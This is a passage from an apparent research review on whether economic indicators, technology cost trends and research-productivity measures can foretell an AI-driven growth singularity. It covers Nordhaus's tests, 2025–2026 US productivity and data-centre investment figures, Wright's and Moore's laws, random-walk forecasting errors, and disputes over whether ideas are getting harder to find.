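The elasticity matters most in the theory and is the hardest to measure. Nordhaus found that estimates for capital and labour could not be reliably distinguished from one, and wrote that the data "speak softly if at all". For information capital, the evidence pointed to a figure above one, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) weakens the test further with a model in which output becomes infinite in finite time even though capital and labour can be complements at any given moment, meaning that the elasticity is below one. In this model, accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks, and the growth of data and capital reinforce each other until labour hardly matters.

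Nordhaus called rising productivity growth the central prediction, but a poor way to diagnose the cause, since many other things can raise it.

Capital's share of income has a similar weakness. The model predicts how strongly output responds to extra capital, which equals capital's share of income only in competitive markets. The official figure counts as capital income everything that isn't labour compensation, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of business owners. Nordhaus did not know why the share had risen.

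He got his date of about 2100 by extending the recent trend in capital's share to 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% a year in his simulation. The result is sensitive to the elasticity, σ. In his model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of quality-adjusted capital per worker. Moving from a capital share of 40% to one of 80% raises the ratio sixfold. If quality-adjusted capital per worker grew by 20% a year, this would take about 45 years with an elasticity of 1.25 and about 18 with an elasticity of 2. Extending past shares in a straight line therefore relies on an assumption about the elasticity that the data don't settle.

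The Stanford lab rejected the ratio of capital to output as an indicator because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. It may rise at first, as machines multiply before they add much output, but it should fall later as each machine produces more. Nordhaus's own equation supports this objection. When output is c·A·K, the number of machines per unit of output falls as A rises, and even the quality-adjusted ratio levels off at 1/c.

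Information's share of capital rose mainly because of intellectual property such as software. The share of computers and related equipment had recently been falling.

Nordhaus used the mismeasurement test to address an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agreed that they understate output in several sectors, including mobile phones. But if firms in other industries were buying information tools that were much better than the statistics showed, those firms' output should rise without any measured cause, which would appear as productivity growth outside the technology industry. Nordhaus found no broad increase there.

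### Productivity, pay and capital in 2025 and 2026

Most of Nordhaus's data end by 2015, before the current generation of AI systems. The most recent official figures show faster productivity growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the full year was 2.1%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports from the same release that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

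Economists disagree about whether AI caused the improvement in US productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued early in 2026 that a lift-off had begun in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He described a J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology and see the benefits later. But according to revised official figures in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet (*W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*), productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, the year he said the lift-off began.

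*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle, including how intensively firms use their capacity. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The productivity test is no longer clearly negative, but a rise of 0.7 percentage points between two business cycles is far from growth of 20% a year.

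The change in income shares is more striking. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of business output fell from 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Capital's share, on Nordhaus's broad definition, is therefore 47%, which is 33 points below his 80% threshold. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach the threshold in about 70 years, close to his original date. At the pace of the latest three quarters, it would take about 31 years, though three quarters are far too few to establish a trend.

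The two tests that Nordhaus dropped still give negative results. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity, whereas his model predicts accelerating wages. Some capital goods have also become more expensive. Carollo and colleagues report that rapidly rising demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres.

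The Stanford lab rates twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It estimates how each one behaved up to 2019, simulates how far it might move from its 2010 level by chance, and compares the latest figures with the simulations. A value above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two indicators strong, four mild and six neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation". If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the twelve should have passed the 80th percentile by chance. Six is more than expected, although the indicators overlap and tend to move together.

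Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets received the two strong ratings. Both had been rising for years, and the lab notes that they have continued to rise. Because the lab's method compares them with a flat line from 2010, an old trend that continues will eventually count as strong evidence, so these ratings can't show that AI changed anything. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity all rated neutral.

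### Data-centre investment

AI has affected investment much more clearly than productivity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, already more than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* includes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of $10.3 trillion in spending between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways or highways took.

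Estimates of how much this spending has added to growth differ widely. Furman calculated that US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without data centres and information technology, and that investment in these categories accounted for 92% of growth in that period (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Another estimate attributed 39% of growth in 2025 to AI, and Goldman Sachs attributed almost none. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* traces much of the disagreement to imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so a chip made in Asia is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import.

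Furman's later estimate allows for this. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the economy's actual path with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, and it raised GDP by only 0.3%. Including the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

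Both effects come from demand, so they would look much the same even if the new data centres turned out to be useless. Furman left any productivity gains out of the calculation. He believes a small gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Capital is shifting towards information, as Nordhaus's model predicts, but information-processing equipment has only returned to its share of all business equipment in the early 2000s, after which growth did not accelerate.

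### Interest rates and expected growth

Investors have reason to react before productivity rises. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish formalised this argument, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds because of it. If AI also makes capital more productive, firms will pay more to borrow, which pushes rates up further.

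The textbook version is

r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If everyone were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in five years' time, a ten-year bond would have to yield about 17%, the average of the two rates.

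Actual yields are far lower, so bond investors don't regard an explosion within a decade as certain, though they could still think it possible. In the same example, a 50% chance of the jump gives a yield of about 7.7%, and a 10% chance gives only about 3.8%, compared with 3% when there is no chance. Money is worth little to its owner if it arrives when everyone is already rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future in which the jump doesn't happen. Budget deficits or a change in central bank policy could easily move yields by the 0.8 points that a 10% chance adds.

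An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker rated real interest rates as neutral, and by July 2026 it rated them as mild evidence. The lab commented both times that rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Furman's analysis offers an ordinary explanation. The investment boom came when the economy was already at full employment, so the central bank had to keep rates higher to contain inflation. This would raise real rates even if nobody expected explosive growth.

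Event studies try to isolate AI's effect by looking at the days around a piece of news. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas rising expectations of explosive growth should push them up. In a simple model of saving, the fall means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or thought that extreme outcomes (great abundance or human extinction) had become less likely.

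The result counts against the idea that each new model convinced investors that an explosion was nearer. It is weaker evidence about what they already believed, because prices respond only to surprises. An impressive model that fell slightly short of expectations could lower yields even among investors who expected a transformation. There were also few major releases in the two years, and other news affects bonds in the weeks after each release.

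More fundamentally, the level of interest rates is an ambiguous signal. Fear of a catastrophe would also raise rates, since people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. People who expect AI to take their jobs and enrich others would save more, which would lower rates. Economists also disagree about whether rates would rise or fall as growth accelerated. Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that real rates would fall to zero, but this seems inconsistent with his own equation, in which a machine costs one unit of output and yields c·A, a return that keeps rising.

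### How much warning the tests could give

Critics of Nordhaus on the web forum LessWrong argue that economic data would not show a singularity until it had begun. They are largely right about productivity, wages and income shares, which measure effects that machines have already had. The Stanford lab accepts this limitation and says it chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators.

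Nordhaus's simulation gives decades of warning, but only because he assumed that machines improve at a constant rate and that the elasticity never changes. If AI systems became able to do most jobs within a few years, the elasticity itself would jump, and the slow drift of capital's share beforehand would not have predicted the change. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* complained that the paper applies an opinionated model to a small amount of short-term data. The negative results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when Nordhaus ran the tests, but much weaker evidence about the decades after that.

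Defenders of economic indicators can reply that firms and investors look ahead, so investment and asset prices should move before productivity does. Data-centre spending rose above its trend from mid-2024, and in late 2026 economists were still arguing about whether productivity had responded. Stock prices also moved early. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

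These signals are early but not specific. Investors also poured money into railways and fibre-optic cable, and growth did not become explosive. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, estimates the productivity gain that would justify current AI investment. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital goods in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The paper estimates that a boom raising productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7 would justify the spending. This is what firms must believe if they are investing sensibly, but they may be mistaken, or they may be spending because they fear falling behind one another. A gain of that size in one sector would also be much less than a singularity.

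A more specific early sign would be a sector that could expand with almost no human labour. The Stanford lab looks for one by tracing each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain and calculating the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without people, and this could happen in electronics long before it showed in national output. As of July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any sector was below its peak earlier this century.

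## Cost and performance trends of individual technologies

Forecasters can learn from the separate histories of many technologies, but from only one history of world economic output. Researchers have collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, so they can check whether a method that works for one product also works for others. They can also measure how quickly the method's errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead.

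### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. The doubling time later lengthened to two years, as *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts. Researchers now also use *Moore's law* for a broader claim, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that this version lets them compare very different technologies. In symbols,

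C = C₀·e^(μt)

where C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years elapsed, and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by just under 10% a year.

*Wright's law* comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

C = C₀·(Z/Z₀)^ω

Here Z is cumulative production and Z₀ is its starting value. If ω is −0.32, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, which is roughly what early studies reported. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

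If solar panel production suddenly began growing twice as fast, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws for predicting technology costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law based on yearly production, and two that combined several predictors. They ran hindcasts of each law from every possible starting year. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by Moore's law. A law combining time with cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that they left it out of the ranking. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the choice of law mattered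 little overall.

Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose it grows as Z = Z₀·e^(rt). Then t equals ln(Z/Z₀)/r, and putting this into Moore's law gives

C = C₀·(Z/Z₀)^(μ/r)

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate μ while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, cost follows Wright's law with exponent ω = μ/r, a relationship Devendra Sahal published in 1979. When production grows at a steady rate, researchers therefore can't tell from cost data whether time or experience lowered the cost. Separating the two requires data on technologies whose production stalled or jumped, and the database contained too few of these.

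### Forecasting cost as a random walk

Nagy and his colleagues fitted a trend line through all the past data. When the latest price is above the line, such a forecast drops back to it at once, and their forecast for solar electricity fell sharply in its first year for this reason. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

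y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. With K = 0.15, cost typically departs from its trend by about 15% in a year. Each shock permanently changes the starting point for later years.

The forecaster estimates the drift over the past m years as (y_t − y_(t−m))/m. Only the first and last costs of that period affect the result. To forecast τ years ahead, she adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. If the cost halved over the past ten years, she forecasts that it will halve again over the next ten.

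The error in this forecast has two causes. New shocks accumulate after the forecast date, and because they are independent, their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also wrong, since past shocks distorted it. Its variance is K²/m, and multiplying a wrong drift by τ years multiplies the variance by τ². Together these give

error variance = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The formula treats K as known. A forecaster who estimates K from the same m steps should expect the mean squared error, relative to her estimate of K², to be larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

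Farmer and Lafond added a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's unusual price change to carry over into the next. They let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous one. The error variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)]

which reduces to the simpler formula when θ is zero.

They tested this by hindcasting with m = 5, so each forecast used only six years of prices, and made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but without the correction the predicted mean squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. Setting θ = 0.63 removed most of the gap. They chose that value to match the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice, although a single value had to work at all 20 horizons. Estimating θ from each technology's own prices and averaging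 the results gave only 0.25, which the distribution of forecast errors ruled out. The model may therefore be missing something that makes real errors larger.

The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

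### Errors at 5, 20 and 100 years

The table applies the formula with K = 0.15 and m = 20. The factors show how far one standard deviation lies above or below the central forecast.

| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Error in drift (τ²/m) | One standard deviation | With θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
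| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 125 | factor of 7.3 | factor of 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | factor of 39 | factor of about 150 |

At 20 years the variance is 0.15² × 40 = 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.95, and e^0.95 is about 2.6. If the central forecast is $10, roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall between $3.90 and $26. At 100 years the variance is 0.15² × 600 = 13.5, and roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall between about 25 cents and $390 for the same central forecast.

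Future shocks cause most of the forecast error when the horizon τ is shorter than the record m used to estimate the drift. Shocks and error in the drift contribute equally when τ = m, and the drift error contributes more at longer horizons. Twenty years of data determine the drift only to within about 3.4 percentage points a year. An error of that size changes a five-year forecast by about 18% and a century-long forecast by a factor of 29. A longer record therefore helps most with distant forecasts, if the old data still describe the same process.

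The direction of change is easier to forecast than its size. If a cost has been falling by 10% a year, the model with autocorrelation gives a 74% chance that it will be lower next year and a 94% chance that it will be lower in 20 years.

Computing technologies are harder to forecast than this example suggests, because technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. K is about 0.02 for milk, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With K = 0.24 and no autocorrelation, one standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of 4.6 at 20 years and about 360 at 100 years.

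The 100-year figures are also extrapolated far beyond the tests. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with horizons of up to 73 years and found little change, but only American milk had a record long enough to test horizons beyond 34 years. At horizons of more than 11 years, they also found signs that costs were falling more slowly than forecast.

### Experience curves and the price of solar panels

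Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested whether knowing future production improves cost forecasts, as it should if production drives costs down. They used 51 technologies, nearly all of the 53 in the earlier study, and related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production. Their hindcasts used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

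Their explanation is that cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production, because one bad year barely changes the total. If yearly production grows at a rate g with volatility σ, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of about σ·√tanh(g/2). With g and σ both at 10%, this is only 2.2%. Cumulative production then grows at a nearly constant rate, so it adds little information beyond the date.

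Other researchers disagree about how the two laws compare. Stephan Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves forecast far better than time trends. Christopher Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Falling costs may also cause experience to grow, since a cheaper product sells more.

The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond forecast prices up to 2030 using a drift of −0.10 and K = 0.15, both estimated from the last 33 yearly changes, and θ = 0.63. These inputs give a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030 and a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013.

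Panel prices have since fallen by well over half. This is a weak test, because the forecast had put the probability of a fall at about 95%. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes better evidence on the size of forecast errors, from a 2021 study that compared expert forecasts, Moore's law and Wright's law with the actual costs of six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how far costs would fall. This is the opposite of the long-horizon bias in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, so forecasters can't adjust every forecast in the same direction.

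Lafond and colleagues repeated the solar forecast with a longer price record. They estimated a drift of −0.12 and a 23% fall in price for each doubling of cumulative production. They assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37% a year, in which case the two laws gave almost the same forecast.

The assumption about production may be the weakest part of such a forecast. Farmer and Lafond noted that simply extrapolating solar energy's growth would bring it to 20% of energy consumption by 2027, and the world is far below that share. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. If growth in production causes costs to fall, as Wright's law suggests, slower growth will eventually slow the fall in cost.

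### Computing over the long run

The cost of computing matters most for singularity forecasts, and its record is unusually long. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines from 1850 to 2006 with a person calculating by hand. He measured the oldest machines by how fast they could add. A 1909 report by the manufacturer Burroughs, for example, found that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as one without. For recent computers, he used standard sets of demanding tasks. He found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

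Almost all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. The table converts the estimated rates to ordinary percentages and adds newer figures from Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023).

| Source and measure | Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, whole machines | 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| | 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
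| | 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, standard processors | 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 28% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 17% | 3.7 years |

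In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether progress in information technology had been exponential. They examined data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six resulting series reach back to the nineteenth century. The researchers used only record-breaking machines and fitted a family of curves that includes both the exponential and the hyperbola. They could reject a constant growth rate for all six series, and doubling times had become shorter.

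They calculated a blow-up date for each measure from the fitted hyperbola, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be informative. They also couldn't show that the hyperbola was the right curve. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted slightly better for five of the six measures, after a penalty for the extra constants, and the double exponential that Kurzweil had proposed came a close third. As with world output, the data are not enough to distinguish a continuous acceleration from one large jump, though the break Nordhaus found in the 1940s suggests a jump.

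The time for costs to halve has grown since 2005, which is evidence against continuous acceleration. The comparison with earlier prices isn't exact, because Nordhaus priced whole machines while Coyle and Hampton priced chips, mostly those in servers. Coyle and Hampton's average for standard processors after 2015 is a fall of 3% a year. Without one benchmark on which costs rose, it would be about 9%, which is still well below the earlier rates.

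An engineering limit explains part of the slowdown. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip without increasing its power use. When that relationship stopped holding, heat kept chips from running faster. Graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, then took over some of the work. Kurzweil expected this kind of succession, but the prices of graphics processors also fell more slowly after 2015.

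### What cost trends leave out

All of these methods require several years of past prices, so they can't be used for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Many singularity forecasts depend on such a technology, such as a machine that can do all of a researcher's work. The existing data also come mainly from products that somebody chose to study. Lafond and his colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, and products that failed early are unlikely to have left long price records.

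The equations also have no lower limit on cost, but coal-fired electricity does. Fuel makes up about 40% of its cost and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend, so cheaper power plants can't reduce the total below the cost of the coal they burn. For chips, *The real cost of sequencing* describes the same succession of S-curves as Kurzweil did, and a random walk fitted to the combined trend can't be used to predict whether another innovation will arrive. Chip companies also used Moore's law to plan their research, so the forecast may have helped bring about the progress it predicted. They may not be able to sustain that effort, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years.

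A cost trend can also give the date when a price crosses a threshold. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper. With solar prices falling by about 10% a year, the two would cost the same after 11 years, and the method also gives the probability of this happening earlier or later than that. Kurzweil's forecast of when $1,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain has the same form, but his threshold is much less certain than a competitor's price. If the estimate of the brain's capacity is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by 20 years if the cost of computing halves every two years, and by 37 years at the latest rate for graphics processors.

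A lower price also doesn't determine what people will do with a technology. Between 2005 and 2015, the cost of computation on standard processors fell by almost 90%, while productivity growth slowed in many countries. Coyle and Hampton concluded that a shortage of computing power is not what holds productivity back. To benefit from cheap computing, firms also need software, skilled workers and new ways of organising their work, and only a minority have managed this.

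## Papers, patents and research productivity as measures of scientific progress

Each cost trend covers a single technology, but an intelligence explosion would speed up research itself, so forecasters have also looked for a measure of how fast science advances. Most available figures measure scientific activity, such as papers published or money spent on laboratories. Progress is what that activity achieves, such as a denser chip or a lower death rate from cancer. It has no agreed unit, and activity could double while progress stayed the same.

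### Counting papers and researchers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price held that science grows exponentially. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested this by combining four databases of publications, one of which reaches back to 1665. They found that the total number of publications had grown by 4.1% a year on average, doubling every 17.3 years. The rate varied between periods:

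| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

At the most recent growth rate, about half of all papers ever published came out in the previous 14 years. But growth was fastest in the nineteenth century, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate keeps rising. The early figures are also the least certain, because three of the four databases have no data from before 1800 and the researchers had to estimate the missing values.

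Price expected growth to slow eventually, since money and people are limited. Bornmann and his colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the whole record better than an S-curve. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks exponential.

More papers could mean that each scientist achieves more, or that there are more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. These scientists put their names on more papers over time, but they also had more co-authors. After dividing the credit for each paper among its co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen and in most fields had fallen. The number of papers therefore mainly measures how many people do research.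 Some economists use it that way, counting papers about a disease to measure the effort spent on it.

### Research productivity

To measure progress separately from effort, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided one by the other. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of A / S

where A is a measure of technology, such as crop yields, and S is the effective number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once raised yields by 2% a year and the same 2% now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

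They usually calculated S, the number of effective researchers, by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men. A firm that spends $10 million when such men earn an average of $50,000 has 200 effective researchers, whether it spends the money on people or equipment. Less able researchers should earn less, so the measure also partly adjusts for differences in talent.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, research effort at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research, ranging from a factor of 8 under the narrowest industry-wide definition to 26 under the broadest.

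The table shows some of their other results. For heart disease and cancer, they measured progress by years of life saved and effort by the number of publications.

| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 years |
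| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 11 years |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (it rose 1.7-fold) | – |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 years |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 years |
| All cancers, all papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 years |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |

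In medicine, measured research productivity depends heavily on which research is counted as input. If only clinical trials count as cancer research, productivity fell 4.8-fold instead of 1.2-fold. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a field can become easier to find for a while.

A decline in research productivity within each field might be harmless if researchers kept opening new fields, so Bloom and his colleagues also examined the whole economy. They measured its progress by total factor productivity growth, which was stable or slowing while research effort rose 23-fold.

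The consequences for a singularity depend on how quickly research gets harder. Bloom and his colleagues describe this with the equation

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

where α is a constant and a higher β means that each advance makes the next one harder. If S stays fixed, growth slows down. Now suppose that better technology also increases research effort, so that S grows in proportion to A^k. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(k−β), which is the hyperbolic equation with b = k − β. Growth accelerates only if k is larger than β.

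They estimated β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. For each 1% improvement in technology, research effort must rise by more than 0.2% in chips, or more than 3.4% in the whole economy, before growth speeds up. The number of human researchers has not grown fast enough for this, but the number of AI researchers might, if AI restores the feedback from output to labour that Davidson described. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, but starting one would take more additional research.

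### Disputes over what counts as an idea

Whether research productivity fell depends on the unit used to measure progress. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies pointed out that the yearly increase in the number of transistors on a chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. It fell 18-fold only if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count.

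Bloom and colleagues had conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. In a reply published with the critique, they added that ideas have no natural unit and that exponential growth is what raises living standards. This answer is good enough for forecasting a singularity, because a singularity requires at least exponential growth and it therefore makes sense to ask how much research is needed to sustain that growth.

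Guzey and colleagues also objected to using total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Recessions, regulation and management all affect it, and it largely excludes free services such as Wikipedia. This objection weakens Bloom and his colleagues' result for the whole economy, but not their results for crops and chips, where they measured progress directly.

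Part of the decline in research productivity may be temporary. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college and the added researchers were less able on average. Average ability should stop falling when the share of workers in research stops rising. Accounting for this fall made the long-run growth rate predicted by standard models 1.85 times as high. The estimate relies on earnings as a guide to ability, and the direct data on researchers' earnings begin only in the 1990s.

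A more direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which uses patents to count ideas and covers all US private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Each firm's patents also became more responsive to its spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained 4.8% more.

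To check whether firms were patenting more trivial inventions, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to the magazine Asterisk, firms now obtain three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. However, nobody can identify a breakthrough patent until later patents appear, so the measure gives little warning of an acceleration. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and changes in patent law or business strategy can alter the number of patents firms apply for.

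Fort and her colleagues found that patents still predicted growth in a firm's sales per worker about as well as before, but average growth from other causes had declined. One possible explanation is weaker competition, which makes it harder for innovative firms to take customers from less productive ones.

Both sides agree that US research effort has risen greatly without making productivity grow faster, but they disagree about why. If Bloom and his colleagues are right that research is getting harder, a large supply of AI researchers might offset the difficulty. Fort and her colleagues' view implies that more research would produce more inventions, but that something else could still hold back growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, makes this argument about AI.

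### The disruption index

Citations might show whether new work replaces old work or adds to it. The disruption index, or CD index, is based on the assumption that authors who build on a revolutionary paper no longer need to cite earlier work.

Suppose that in the five years after a paper appears, ten later papers cite it, the older works in its reference list, or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite the new paper and some of the older works, and two cite only the older works. The index is

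(6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4

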